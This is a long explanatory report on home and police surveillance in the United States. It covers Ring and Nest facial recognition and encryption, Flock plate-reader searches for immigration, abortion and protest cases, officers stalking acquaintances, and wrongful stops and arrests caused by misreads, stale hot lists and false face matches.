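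Ring's support pages, as described in Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, say that Ring deletes an unnamed profile after 30 days in which the software has not recognized the person, and any profile after 180 such days. These limits suit a stranger who comes to the door once, but a mail carrier who comes every day would restart the count with each visit, so the profile could last as long as the carrier keeps the route.

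### People who never agreed

Everything above depends on the choices of the camera's owner, but the camera also records visitors, neighbors and delivery workers, who have no say in those choices. They may not know the camera picks up sound. In 2022 EFF cited a Consumer Reports finding that Ring devices could record conversations from up to 25 feet away, and Amazon would not commit to turning audio recording off by default.

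Delivery workers probably encounter more of these cameras than anyone else. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in 20 had facial recognition turned on, software would process a driver's face seven or eight times per shift. Amazon both sells the doorbells and sends drivers to them, and the drivers can't avoid the cameras without refusing the work.

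*At the Digital Doorstep* (2022), a study by Aiha Nguyen and Eve Zelickson for the research institute Data & Society, describes how customers use doorbell cameras to manage delivery workers. A customer can watch a delivery from another city, give instructions through the speaker and send a clip to the driver's employer. The driver can lose their job as a result, even though the police are not involved.

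People who don't own Ring doorbells have also tried to sue over them. Michelle Wise brought an Illinois case over doorbells that filmed passersby, and in August 2022 a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss her biometric claims. The judge could not yet tell whether Ring could identify particular people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ring Loses Bid to Dismiss Biometric Claims Over Doorbell Cameras* (2022). Ring said at the time that none of its products had facial recognition, as MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells* reports, but that is no longer true.

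Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued in the same federal district in 2026. He says Familiar Faces collected his face data when he visited friends and relatives, and he wants to represent everyone in the country whose face it has processed. Ring withholds the feature in some places but not in Virginia, so he relies on broader laws, including those on consumer protection, computer crime and intrusion on privacy.

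Amazon and Ring have asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that the software processed their faces, and that general state laws cannot create biometric rights that legislators never passed (Kimery, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, September 22, 2026). The second argument may well be legally stronger. The first shows how hard it is for a visitor to bring such a case, because only the owner and Ring know whether the feature was on.

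### Employee access, hackers and encryption

People other than the police have also seen Ring footage. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case over Ring's privacy and security failures. The FTC said that one former employee had viewed thousands of videos belonging to female customers, and that hackers had exploited weak protections to get into about 55,000 US accounts. Amazon agreed to pay $5.8 million but denied breaking the law, according to TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026).

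Besides the payment, the FTC's order required Ring to delete videos and face data it had obtained before 2018, along with any algorithms it had built from recordings its staff had reviewed unlawfully. Ring also had to restrict human review of videos, require a second login step for employees and customers, and report unauthorized viewing to the FTC.

Ring's most recent answer to such worries is end-to-end encryption, offered since 2021, which leaves the only keys to a recording with the owner's own devices. Few of Ring's newer features work with it, because Ring's servers cannot analyze video that they cannot decrypt. *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), a Ring technical paper dated August 26, lists video search, written video descriptions, cloud-based alerts and access for shared users among the features lost. Consumer Reports also lists person detection, facial recognition and round-the-clock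 recording, but according to Ring's newer paper, round-the-clock recording still works.

The same paper describes a new default, Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), which Ring began introducing in phases in September 2026. The encryption key changes every five minutes. The owner's devices keep every key, while Ring holds a copy in an isolated part of its servers and uses it to run the features the owner has turned on. After 24 hours, Ring irreversibly overwrites its copy. If the owner later plays or shares an old clip, the app gives Ring the key only for as long as that task takes. Newer cameras encrypt video before sending it, while Ring encrypts video from older cameras when it arrives.

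TAKE could greatly reduce what police can get from Ring. Ring's current guidelines for police class video under either kind of encryption as inaccessible to the company. TechSpot reports that a spokesperson told Gizmodo Ring would still hand over the encrypted files in response to a valid demand, but police would need the owner's keys to watch them. Fight for the Future, which rarely praises Ring, calls TAKE a victory.

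Ring's encryption leaves some gaps. Ring holds working keys for the first day, so police may still ask a court to make it use them. Changing the encryption affects only new recordings, so with the default storage period, a customer who switches in December could apparently have readable video on Ring's servers until June. Police can also take a warrant to the owner, and Ring's encryption no longer protects any clip the owner sends them.

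### Google Nest and other brands

Google's Nest cameras raise many of the same problems. A Nest spokesperson cited the same federal law on emergency disclosure that Ring relies on, according to a CNET text reproduced on pickguide.pages.dev. Three lawsuits accuse Google of using Nest's Familiar Face Detection feature to store the faceprints of passersby without consent. A court has combined them as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*, and an amended complaint is due on October 19, 2026, according to *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026). There was no settlement as of the page's October 3 update. Both Google and Ring have kept face recognition switched off in Illinois, SmarterArticles reports.

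Owners can avoid some of these problems by buying a different camera. Consumer Reports recommends several that store video at home, so police have no company archive to request. It says none of their makers has a direct police partnership like Ring's. Apple's HomeKit Secure Video stores recordings in the cloud with end-to-end encryption and can still tell a person from a package. It needs an Apple TV or HomePod in the house, presumably because the analysis runs there instead of on Apple's servers. In October 2026, Apple announced its own doorbell, which also recognizes familiar faces.

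## Who searches the shared databases, and for what?

Most searches of Flock's network appear to be for ordinary police work. The best recent evidence comes from the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), the state police. Runnels (2026), in *DPS will continue its vast Flock camera network in Texas*, analyzed about 615,000 searches of the department's cameras in June 2026. Officers gave reasons such as auto theft, missing persons and drug offenses. Over 9% of the searches were for traffic infractions, including running a stop sign, and only 111 searches mentioned immigration enforcement or the agencies that do it.

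The Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS) had said that only agencies with signed agreements could use its data, and 206 Texas departments had signed one. But its own log showed searches by 3,075 agencies, most of them in other states. After the reporter asked about the difference, DPS said it would limit access.

### What a log records

Flock gives each customer two monthly logs, one of searches by its own staff and one of searches of its cameras by outsiders. Each entry lists the searcher, the time, the target, the stated reason, the number of networks and cameras searched, and any case number, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). The logs don't show what a search found or what happened to the driver.

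Outsiders usually get these logs through public records requests, and many agencies resist. The Washington researchers requested them from 48 agencies. Five cities refused to release the log of outside searches, arguing that it was not a public record because nobody on their staff had reviewed it. Sedro-Woolley said it had never run either report, so no records existed.

North Richland Hills, Texas, asked a privacy campaigner for $2.3 million up front to search its records on Flock errors, misuse and effectiveness. *Texas Flock records are harder to get and more expensive* (Runnels, 2026) notes that Sealy, another Texas city, gave the same man more than 400,000 pages for free. Published studies therefore draw more on agencies willing to release their records, which may well be the more careful ones.

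### Searches for immigration authorities

In May 2025, 404 Media found that local police around the country were searching Flock's network on behalf of the immigration agency ICE. ICE had no contract with Flock (The Barbed Wire, 2025), so it relied on local officers who had access. Reporters could identify these searches only because officers had typed "ICE" or "illegal immigration" as the reason.

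In much of the country, local police can legally share Flock camera data with ICE. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, and that help can include Flock data. Washington State, however, bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights compared agencies' logs with their sharing settings and still found federal searches in the state.

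At least eight Washington agencies appeared to have turned on direct sharing with the US Border Patrol in 2025. The Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it. Officers from other states ran thousands more searches of Washington cameras for reasons such as "immigration" and "criminal alien". In Spokane County, RANGE Media's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* (2025) counted more than 1,000 immigration searches in six months, over 700 of them with "ICE" as the only stated reason.

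The researchers found one Washington agency that had itself clearly run searches on ICE's behalf. On May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and entered "ICE" as the reason. The center says this almost certainly broke state law.

Police officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood told Government Technology that they learned of the Border Patrol's searches from the researchers. Yet Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight agencies that seem to have switched on direct sharing.

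It is still unclear how the Border Patrol got into the other ten departments' data. Flock had run an undisclosed pilot program with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, and later admitted that it had "communicated poorly". The departments may also have ticked the box for national lookup without realizing that it included federal agencies. The records the researchers received don't show whether this happened.

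Flock Safety rejected the report in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), saying that it never shares customer data without the customer's knowledge or permission and that it had already removed federal agencies from state and national lookup. The statement does not account for the ten departments.

Limiting access to agencies within the state seems to have helped prevent immigration-related searches, though not always. Mount Vernon and Olympia did this, and neither city's log contained any. Lynnwood also listed only Washington agencies, but its log still contained such searches.

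Similar findings have come from other states. *Worried about surveillance, some states enact privacy laws* (Chatlani, 2026) reports that the ACLU of Colorado counted more than 1,400 searches for ICE in Denver's logs from June 2024 to August 2025. In August 2026, the New York privacy group S.T.O.P. and the civil rights organization LatinoJustice documented explicit ICE searches by police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga. They also suspect the State Police of hiding immigration searches behind generic labels, but they infer this from search patterns, which is weaker evidence.

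Even an explicit entry can be ambiguous. Police in Kent, Washington, logged searches as "HSI assist", referring to Homeland Security Investigations. That agency has traditionally investigated trafficking and child exploitation. But in 2025 the government reportedly diverted about 90% of the agency's staff to help with deportations, so the Kent searches could have been for either kind of work.

### The Texas abortion search

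On May 9, 2025, a sergeant in the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock twice for a woman's car. Both times he entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The first search covered a week of records from 17,684 cameras, and the second covered a month of records from 83,345. The second included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal, as 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide* reported later that month.

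Sheriff Adam King said the search was for the woman's safety. He told 404 Media that her family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock repeated his account, saying that deputies were looking for a missing person and had never investigated her for a crime.

Records that EFF later obtained contradict much of this. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective described the case as a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The first call to the sheriff's office came from the woman's partner, more than two weeks after the abortion, and the affidavit does not mention worried relatives. Deputies collected evidence of the abortion from him and asked the district attorney's office about charging the woman, but learned that Texas law did not allow it.

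A week after the search, the woman came to the sheriff's office. Deputies interviewed her about the abortion and looked through her text messages before they learned that she had come to report her partner for choking her and putting a gun to her head. Prosecutors later charged him in connection with the assault.

The sergeant's own report gives the sheriff's account some support. He wrote that the partner's call did not make sense, that he feared the man had hurt the woman and her children, and that he wanted to find out which city they were in. Flock showed that the car had been in Dallas, but not recently. But the sergeant wrote the report on June 5, almost a week after the search became national news, and he did not explain the reason he had entered in the log.

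The sergeant may have been worried about the woman while his colleagues were investigating her. The records show that King was wrong to say she was never under investigation, but they can't show what the sergeant was thinking when he ran the search.

Another report surfaced later, written by a deputy using Draft One, an Axon product that uses AI to draft police reports from body-camera audio. According to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, the report mentions that deputies discussed "the legal implications of the situation" and concludes that no criminal charges applied. The body-camera footage might show what the deputies wanted, but the sheriff's office has refused to release it. Flock's spokesman replied, correctly, that authorities had said explicitly that the woman could not be charged, but deputies had consulted prosecutors about charging her.

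### Searches tied to protests

EFF also collected logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It found hundreds of protest-related searches by more than 50 agencies, or fewer than one in 10,000 of all the searches logged. EFF found them by looking for "protest" and related words in the reason field and comparing search dates with known demonstrations, so it would have missed any that officers logged as "investigation".

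Some of these searches concerned possible crimes against protesters. An Arizona state officer logged three searches for "no kings rock threat", a reference to the nationwide No Kings marches against the Trump administration. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches based on a tip that someone meant to cause harm during protests.

In most cases, though, officers named no crime. Tulsa police logged at least 38 searches related to protests. Police in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 networks for a car with a Tennessee plate around the time of a rally about immigration policy and mental health, giving "protest veh" as the reason. In Tempe, Arizona, officers apparently looked for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. Delaware State Police ran nine searches related to Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that uses civil disobedience.

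One Border Patrol case shows how hard it can be to separate protest from crime. An officer ran seven searches for a motorist, giving the reason as assault on an agent. The motorist had raised a middle finger at vehicles carrying detainees, then allegedly pulled in front of one and slowed down, forcing it to brake hard. Federal prosecutors charged him.

A one-word entry such as "protest" doesn't prove that police were tracking people for their opinions, since they might have been investigating a hit-and-run nearby. But beSpacific's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (2026), quoting 404 Media, describes a 2025 webinar in which Flock showed police how to monitor No Kings marches and "small parades" with its cameras and the police's own databases.

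### Officers who tracked people they knew

Authorities have charged at least 50 officers with misusing plate readers or accused them of it, and 46 of those officers used Flock's system. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) based this August count on police and court records, building on local news reports and cases compiled by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had looked up wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Some of the cases are still only accusations.

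Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, used Flock to search for the cars of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. Bakely had checked her car for trackers before he told her he was using Flock. He claimed to have looked only once, but she found the other searches on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public records laws. A judge denied her a restraining order for lack of evidence of ongoing abuse. State agents arrested Steffman in November 2025 on charges including stalking, and he died before trial.

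Courts have convicted other officers. A California jury found former deputy Alexander Vanny guilty of ten charges, including stalking his former fiancée, and he received six years in prison. More arrests have followed. A Kentucky officer allegedly used plate readers more than 2,000 times to track his ex-girlfriend, according to WTXL's *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026).

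In August 2026 Savannah, Georgia, fired four police officers and two civilian employees after an internal investigation found searches for relatives and acquaintances. Stateline reports that Flock's "Audit Assistance" tool, which looks for unusual patterns such as repeated searches for one car, had flagged the activity. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation then arrested three of the officers and one of the civilians, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras* (2026).

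Several other Georgia departments have found misuse. Albany fired five officers, who also face charges (Putman, 2026, *5 Ga. officers fired, charged after alleged misuse of LPR system*). Fayetteville fired three after an audit. They had allegedly looked up their own plates or those of people they knew (Abusaid and Rolfes, 2026, *3 more Georgia police officers fired over alleged Flock camera misuse*). In Norcross, where the audit tool also helped uncover misuse, one officer was fired and another resigned (Focal News, *Norcross Police Dismiss Two Officers Over Flock License Plate Reader Misuse*).

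Georgia's police are not necessarily worse than police elsewhere. Misuse of plate readers is a specific crime in Georgia, the state bureau investigates it, and several departments there have checked their logs. Idaho has no specific law against it, and the attorney general brought no charges against a sheriff there who searched for his wife's car several times a day. The sheriff said he was testing the system's reliability.

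The known cases cannot give a rate of misuse, because they include only officers who were caught, and most departments may not have looked very hard. Flock has 140,000 active users, so 46 cases would be about one user in 3,000. David Ulevitch, a partner at Flock investor Andreessen Horowitz, called the number "infinitesimally small". But the Post's own reporting later led to the discipline of two officers whose departments had not done basic oversight, according to *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network* (2026).

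*The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents, but these include wrongful stops as well as stalking, so the total isn't a count of stalking cases.

### Why the stated reason proves little

The person who runs a search also enters the reason for it, so an officer can make an improper search look routine in the log. In Menasha, Wisconsin, prosecutors say officer Cristian Morales ran searches to find out whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic and labeled them "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty.

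Honest officers also often give little detail about why they are searching. About 20% of the searches EFF reviewed had vague reasons such as "investigation" or "suspect". In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% were linked to a criminal case. Before Flock introduced a menu of reasons, officers could get past its filter for banned searches by entering "investigation" or "hehehe", according to the ACLU (2026).

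Embarrassing entries are better evidence, because an officer has little motive to invent them. According to EFF findings reproduced by Techdirt, more than 80 agencies ran hundreds of searches using terms such as "roma" or a slur for Romani people. Many of these searches mentioned no suspected crime. Such entries show how some officers think, but not how many others think the same way and choose their words more carefully.

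The newer menus may make logs more uniform without making them more accurate, because an officer who would once have typed "ICE" might now choose an offense from a list. The 111 immigration searches in the Texas log could therefore mean that such searches are rare, or that fewer of them are clearly labeled.

Case numbers are somewhat better because a supervisor can compare them with a file. Jay Stanley of the ACLU says that requiring a case number would "make lying harder". An officer can still reuse a genuine number from an unrelated case, so the check works only if someone opens the file. The Johnson County searches had a real case number, which EFF used to match them to the death investigation.

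### Borrowed logins and other security failures

A search may also be logged under the wrong person's name. EFF reports that some local officers have lent their Flock logins to federal immigration authorities, whose searches would then be logged as local. Savannah's investigation found that an officer had given an outside police agency access to the city's system.

There is less public evidence about Flock's technical security. WIRED's reporters learned of OS Investigate from files that Flock's login pages exposed, but those files were software, not plate records. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights says that Flock, unlike its major competitors, has refused to let independent analysts test its devices.

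### Who is supposed to catch misuse?

Flock says its customers own their data and decide who can search it. It says police departments are responsible for their officers, and that the logs help expose those who break the rules. "I don't think it's our job to police the police," chief executive Garrett Langley told Forbes in 2025. He considers some misuse inevitable and says the company should help departments catch it afterward.

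An officer who follows an ex in a patrol car may leave no record, but Flock logs every search. Investigators have used those logs to build cases, and the audit tool has found misuse in Georgia.

Customers' control is incomplete, however. A city can choose which agencies may search its cameras, but it has to trust their officers to be truthful about the purpose. It also may not understand its own settings. Renton's list showed 91 other organizations sharing data with its police, yet its officers' searches reached as many as 6,511 networks.

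Flock introduced the audit tool as an option in April 2026, and by August only about one agency in four had turned it on. The company has since said it will require the tool for all police customers by the end of the year.

The ACLU supports giving the tool to every department but objects that no independent party has evaluated it. Flock points out that departments identified more misuse after the tool arrived. As the ACLU argues, that could happen whether the tool catches 95% of offenders or 5%. To find out, outside auditors would have to check a random sample of searches, including ones the tool had not flagged, against case files and officers' personal connections.

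Even an accurate tool would depend on the police supervisors who receive Flock's warnings. In Braselton, the officer searching for Bakely was the chief. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged Tehrangi Chapman, an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating another officer for misusing Flock, with misconduct in July 2026. They alleged that he had used Flock to watch someone and had put a GPS tracker on the person's car.

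## How often are the systems wrong, and what happens to the people affected?

An alert or a search can harm someone even when every officer involved is honest. The camera may misread a plate, or read it correctly and match it to an outdated hot list. Facial recognition may pick out a stranger who resembles the suspect. An officer may also treat a result, even a correct one, as proof when it is only a lead. Nobody keeps a national count of these mistakes, so most of what is known comes from news reports and court cases.

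### How accurately cameras read plates

Independent tests of Flock's cameras are scarce. In 2021 the security research firm IPVM tested Flock's Falcon camera and found errors in 10% of its results, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) by the Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, written in support of the two people suing Norfolk. Flock disputes the test and stopped selling its products to IPVM afterward. But in September 2025 a Flock representative told the city council of Coralville, Iowa, that the company's plate recognition was "about 90%". A spokesperson has put it in the high 90s.

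The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) cites another Flock figure, that its cameras correctly read 93 of every 100 plates. From this, the institute, whose lawyers represent residents suing over the cameras in San Jose and Norfolk, calculates that Flock makes well over a billion inaccurate readings a month. That estimate is probably too high, because the cameras may have failed to read some of the other seven plates at all.

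Most misreads do no harm, because a misread triggers an alert only if the wrong characters match a plate on a hot list. Dirt, plate frames, tilted plates, poor light and look-alike characters make misreads more likely.

### How good readings can produce bad alerts

Suppose a town's cameras make 100,000 reads a day and misread 2% of plates. Suppose also that one misread in 1,000 happens to produce a plate on the hot list. These numbers are invented, but the method works for any town. If *N* is the number of reads, *m* the misread rate and *h* the share of misreads that match the list, the expected number of false alerts is

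*N* × *m* × *h* = 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 2 per day

Suppose that two cars on the list also pass the cameras each day. The software will nearly always read their plates correctly, so the town gets about two correct alerts a day along with the two false ones. Half the alerts are wrong even though 98% of the software's readings are right. That makes 730 false alerts a year. If officers check every photograph and catch 99% of the errors, about seven of those will still get through.

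According to the Institute for Justice, Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts over two years for cars listed as stolen or used in a felony, and its cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them. The institute lists the figure under January 2023, and the software may well have improved since.

The institute found only one place that regularly publishes such errors, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. In some ways this number is more worrying than Roseville's, because police had already pulled these drivers over.

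### What Flock's error figure counts

Flock said in August 2026 that its system produces fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts, according to Stateline. At that rate, Roseville's 1,427 alerts would have contained about 0.01 errors instead of roughly 1,000.

Both figures could be accurate. Flock counts the errors that people report, and an officer who looks at the photograph, sees a different plate and drives on has little reason to report anything. Flock's figure is therefore a minimum, and the true error rate could be far higher. It is also unclear whether Flock would count an alert in which the camera read the plate correctly but the list was out of date, which a police department might regard as its own mistake. Checking a random sample of alerts by hand, against the photographs and the current status of each case, would give a better measure.

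Even the minimum rate of nine reported errors per million alerts could mean many mistakes. If half a percent of Flock's 20 billion monthly scans set off an alert, a share invented for illustration but consistent with Norfolk's, there would be 100 million alerts and 900 reported errors a month.

### Stops that followed a misread

In April 2024 a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 as a 2 and flagged Brandon Upchurch's truck as stolen. An officer set a police dog on him as he was getting out. The officers found out only after handcuffing him that the camera had misread the plate and that he was the truck's registered owner. Upchurch still faced charges of resisting arrest, which authorities later dismissed. The bites left him unable to work as a forklift driver, so he lost his job and then his home, according to the Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law.

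On June 28, 2026, four police cars boxed in the automotive journalist Joel Feder and his wife in Plymouth, Minnesota. Feder (2026) writes in *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* that police had been tracking them with Flock cameras for days. The Institute for Justice attributes the stop to a misread plate on a Range Rover test vehicle. It lists a similar stop in Nebraska that month, involving another car journalist in another Range Rover test vehicle. Plymouth police had days to compare the photographs with the plate they were looking for. The city council voted in September to cancel its Flock contract.

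Sources disagree about what went wrong in Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, when police held Brittany Gilliam and four children at gunpoint and handcuffed members of the family. The Institute for Justice calls it a misread. But in their Norfolk brief, the Innocence Project and Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law cite an Associated Press report that the alert was for a motorcycle with Montana plates. Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates. The camera may have read the characters correctly while the system, or the officers, overlooked the state. Either way, the officers would have known they had stopped the wrong vehicle if they had read the whole alert. The family reached a $1.9 million settlement in 2024.

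Police knew to confirm plate-reader alerts before Flock existed. In San Francisco in 2009, a plate reader on a patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's plate. Department policy required officers to confirm the plate before stopping her, but none did. They held her for 20 minutes, some of that time at gunpoint, before checking it properly. A federal appeals court reasoned that an unconfirmed alert could not justify the stop and let her case go forward.

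Confirming the plate by eye, as Flock advises, would probably have been enough in Toledo, because a 7 and a 2 are easy to tell apart up close. It works less well for an O and a zero, which people also mix up. In Morristown, Tennessee, a camera misread one as the other, and police held a couple at gunpoint in front of their granddaughter, a three-year-old who was still in the car. Comparing the make, color and state with the record of the stolen car would have been a better check. Someone had apparently found the stolen car some time before the stop.

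### Correct reads of outdated lists

On August 6, 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped Amber Newell's car on Interstate 94 with guns drawn after a Flock alert linked the car to a homicide in Milwaukee. The camera had read the plate correctly, and the car had been used in the killing, a Milwaukee police inspector says in FOX6's *Milwaukee police defend Flock cameras amid misuse investigations*. Newell had not been there, but she had lent the car to someone who was. Milwaukee police had already towed, examined and released the car but had not removed the alert.

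Newell told the officers at the roadside that she had just got the car out of evidence and had the papers with her. CBS 58's *'Constant issue'* describes body-camera video in which an officer complains that Milwaukee police "never took it out of the system" and another voice calls this "a constant issue". Police had also stopped her at gunpoint earlier that week. She lost two jobs because of the Brookfield stop, according to *Milwaukee woman retains attorney after Flock camera database error* (Jones, 2026).

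TMJ4 News' *Brookfield police chief defends officers' high-risk traffic stop based on Flock alert* reports that the chief said his officers had not stopped the "wrong" vehicle. He was right about the car, so checking the plate by eye would not have helped. Calling Milwaukee police before the stop would have helped, if there was time. It would have been more reliable for Milwaukee police to cancel the alert when they returned the car.

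The neighboring City of Wauwatosa's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) requires investigating officers to deactivate a hot-list entry as soon as practical once they no longer need it. According to the policy, Flock refreshes the lists tied to state and federal databases every four hours. Those updates cannot fix an entry that is still wrong in the database, and they probably don't affect one that a local officer typed in and forgot. An automatic expiry date would at least limit how long such an entry lasts.

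In 2023, officers in Jackson Township, Ohio, detained Michael Smith over a missing child whom Cleveland police had already found at a hospital. In Colorado, police repeatedly stopped three drivers between August 2025 and April 2026 because officers had mistakenly put the drivers' plates on a hot list. Checking whose plate it was before saving the entry should have prevented those stops, and after the first one, officers had good reason to correct the list.

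### When police read too much into a match

By July 2026, the Institute for Justice had counted 27 wrongful stops and arrests involving plate readers. Machine errors explain only about a third of them. The rest involved human mistakes, such as entering the wrong plate or misunderstanding a record. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases, officers pointed guns at someone before they realized the error. That share is probably inflated, because a stop at gunpoint is much more likely to make the news than one that ends in a roadside apology. The list has since grown to 37 entries, one of which is the Roseville statistic.

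Some of the longest jail stays began with a search for a type of car. In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking but had no plate number. Flock's system found one, but it had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in the car, and one passenger spent nearly a month in jail. Comparing the time and place of the sighting with those of the crime should have cleared them.

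Detroit police made a similar mistake with Isoke Robinson in 2023. Witnesses to a drive-by shooting had described a Dodge Charger, and a camera had recorded hers two miles away. Officers handcuffed her, put her two-year-old son in a patrol car and kept her car for three weeks. Checking the front of her car would have raised serious doubt, because its fog lights were intact and the car in the shooting had none.

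In 2025 an officer in Columbine Valley, Colorado, accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package because Flock had recorded her truck nearby and a doorbell video showed someone who looked roughly like her. She had been visiting her tailor. She had better evidence than most people would, but when she offered the officer video from her dashboard camera, he refused to watch it. Police dropped the charges only after she had spent days gathering evidence of where she had been.

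Part of the problem is what psychologists call *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. The Innocence Project and Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law cite a 2004 study in which people reading mammograms detected 68% of cancers without software, but 52% when the software meant to help them failed. Police stops are a different and often more rushed task, but officers are probably susceptible too.

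### How accurate is facial recognition?

Suppose an investigator searches one million face templates for a person who isn't among them. Suppose also that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. Both numbers are invented. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. With a gallery of 100,000 it would be about 10%. Real comparisons aren't independent, because some people have many near-lookalikes and others have few. But a tiny error rate per comparison can still become a large one per search.

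The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, tests whole searches, in which software compares one face with a gallery of many. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains the two error rates NIST reports: the share of searches that return a false candidate when the person isn't in the gallery, and the share that miss a person who is. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) says that in July 2024, NEC's software missed 0.15% of people at a setting that let one search in 1,000 produce a false candidate. If the gallery held a million faces and the comparisons were independent, that setting would correspond to about one false match in a billion comparisons.

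The best software has apparently improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported that its software made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs with border pictures. This is a vendor's announcement, and it doesn't include the error rates themselves.

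Mugshots and visa photographs usually show a face from the front, close up and in decent light. A camera on a pole films people from above while they are moving and not posing, and some may be wearing hats. The face may be only a few dozen pixels wide. In 2018, NIST found error rates below 0.2% for good portraits. But for at least 10% of images, aging or poor quality kept the software from clearly separating true matches from false ones, and a person had to decide.

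Side views were harder still. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* reported in 2020 that the company's software, which led that test, missed 39% of people in profile at a strict setting. Those numbers are old, and newer software can match some faces that older software could not. In a NIST presentation, Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Software from 2014 failed to match them, but software from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. NIST tests faces in video separately, and a mugshot score does not measure how well software works on street footage.

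The tests also don't account for how investigators use the software. Police may use older software or a looser setting, or look through a list of candidates whose scores are all low.

### Arrests after a false face match

Robert Williams was one of the first people in the United States known to have been arrested because of a false face match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him over a theft at a watch store more than a year earlier. Michigan State Police software had matched the store's video to his driver's license photo. He spent 30 hours in detention before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Digital Trends' *ACLU files complaint against Detroit police for false facial recognition test*.

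Police often try to confirm a face match with a photo lineup, but the lineup can repeat the software's mistake. The software has picked someone who looks like the suspect, usually more so than the other people in the lineup, so a witness tends to choose that person. In *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, an ACLU article from spring 2026, Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups. Detroit no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup.

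In several cases, police already had a reason to doubt the match.

| Person arrested | What didn't fit | Check that would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints pointed to someone else | Waiting for the laboratory results |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | His arms were covered in tattoos | Comparing his arms with the suspect's |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant | Comparing her build with the suspect's |
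| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect | Checking the description, and calling Amazon, for which the suspect made deliveries |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | She lived far from Fargo, North Dakota, where police sought her | Finding out where she had been |

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she babysat four young children, and she spent six months in jail. She is now seeking $10 million from Fargo and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

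Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, so they had even less reason to be careful.

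The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. They did not investigate a name written on one of the fraudulent checks or find out whether Williams could have been in Maryland. Her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. After the last charges were dropped, the jail released her in December without a phone or money, halfway across the country from home.

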